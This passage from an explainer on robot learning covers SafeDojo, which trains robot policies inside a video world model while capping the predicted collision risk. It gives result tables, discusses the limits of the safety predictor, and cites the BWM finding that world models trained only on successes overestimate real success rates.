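2. They train Wan 2.2, a general video generator, to predict the images that follow from a robot's movements.
3. They train one small network to recognise success in an image and another, the safety head, to predict the probability of contact at each of the next eight movements.
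4. The policy tries 16 different sequences of movements from the same starting image, and the world model predicts what follows.
5. Each attempt receives a reward for predicted success and a cost equal to the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
6. The algorithm reinforces attempts that do better than the others in the group, with a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the predicted cost below 0.2.

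Averaging only the highest collision probabilities keeps hundreds of harmless movements from masking a brief collision. The average is still a prediction, so keeping it within the limit during training does not guarantee a low collision rate in use.

The table shows how often each policy completed its task without touching an obstacle. All the policies started from the same collision-free demonstrations. Simulation training used only scenes with obstacles near the target, so the second column shows results for unfamiliar arrangements.

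| Further training | Obstacles near target | Obstacles elsewhere on path | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 43.4% | 10% |
| Cost limit without a world model | 45.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
| World model without a cost (WMPO) | 44.9% | 46.1% | 18% |
| World model with a cost limit (*SafeDojo*) | 53.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

The advantage over Zhang and colleagues' cost-limit method was about 8 percentage points in familiar arrangements and practically zero in unfamiliar ones. The difference was much larger on the real robot, with 35 safe successes against 18, but each method had only 50 trials and the only obstacle was a box. The researchers also trained a separate policy for each task, while at least one competing method used one policy for four tasks.

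In tests on a single task, a poor starting value for the Lagrange multiplier could lower safe success by more than the safety head raised it. Changing the value from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered safe success from 58% to 26%, while removing the safety head lowered it from 48% to 38%.

The method also needs a lot of computation. The world model has 14 billion parameters, and training the policies took 32 data-centre GPUs. But it needs fewer dangerous episodes. *SafeDojo* used 750 collision episodes for each group of tasks, while one of the policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' method went through 4,282 unsafe episodes. This difference matters most when the accidents would happen on a real robot.

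### Predicting accidents the model has hardly seen

The safety head distinguished contact from safe movement well in new recordings, scoring between 0.91 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But it had learned from hundreds of labelled collisions. It also makes its prediction from the current situation and the planned movements, before the world model generates the images that follow. When the researchers gave it only the predicted future, safe success on the test task fell from 48% to 36%. These results show that a network can learn to recognise a kind of accident included in its training data, but not that it can predict a kind missing from that data.

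Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BWM*, tested what happens when a world model has seen only successes. They used their model to predict how often a real robot would complete each of six tasks, such as folding a towel and pushing a ball into a box, and compared the predictions with 25 real trials per task.

| | Average success | Pushing the ball | Wiping a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 51% | 32% | 36% |
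| World model trained on successes only | 87% | 96% | 84% |
| World model trained on successes and failures | 59% | 36% | 24% |

When its data contained no failures, the model predicted that almost every push would succeed, but two thirds failed in reality. Adding failures brought its average predicted success rate much closer to the real one and raised the correlation between predicted and real results from 0.16 to 0.91, though that correlation is based on only six tasks. Three other world models predicted average success rates between 78% and 93%, so overestimating success isn't specific to this model.

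A world model trained on many examples of boxes landing safely on hobs, and none of a box catching fire, will probably predict another safe landing. This error is dangerous in safety training because it understates the risk.

Failures in these six tasks were also very common. Suppose a hob is lit in one of every 10,000 episodes and the robot starts a fire in a tenth of those. A set of 1,500 ordinary recordings would have a 1.5% chance of containing a fire. Collecting 750 fires by chance, to match the number of collisions in *SafeDojo*, would take about 75 million episodes, or about 2,000 years for a robot that performs the task 100 times a day.

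Training on general video might fill part of the gap. Both world models start from versions of Wan 2.2, whose training data may well include burning paper. But Tan and colleagues point out that most video models learn to produce convincing images rather than to predict how a control signal changes the world. Neither paper tests fire, heat or spilled liquids.

A developer could instead light the hob repeatedly in OmniGibson, record the fires and train a world model on the recordings. The world model would learn OmniGibson's simplified heat rules, such as giving the whole box a single temperature. To correct those rules, the developer would need recordings of real fires, for instance from boxes burned in a laboratory.
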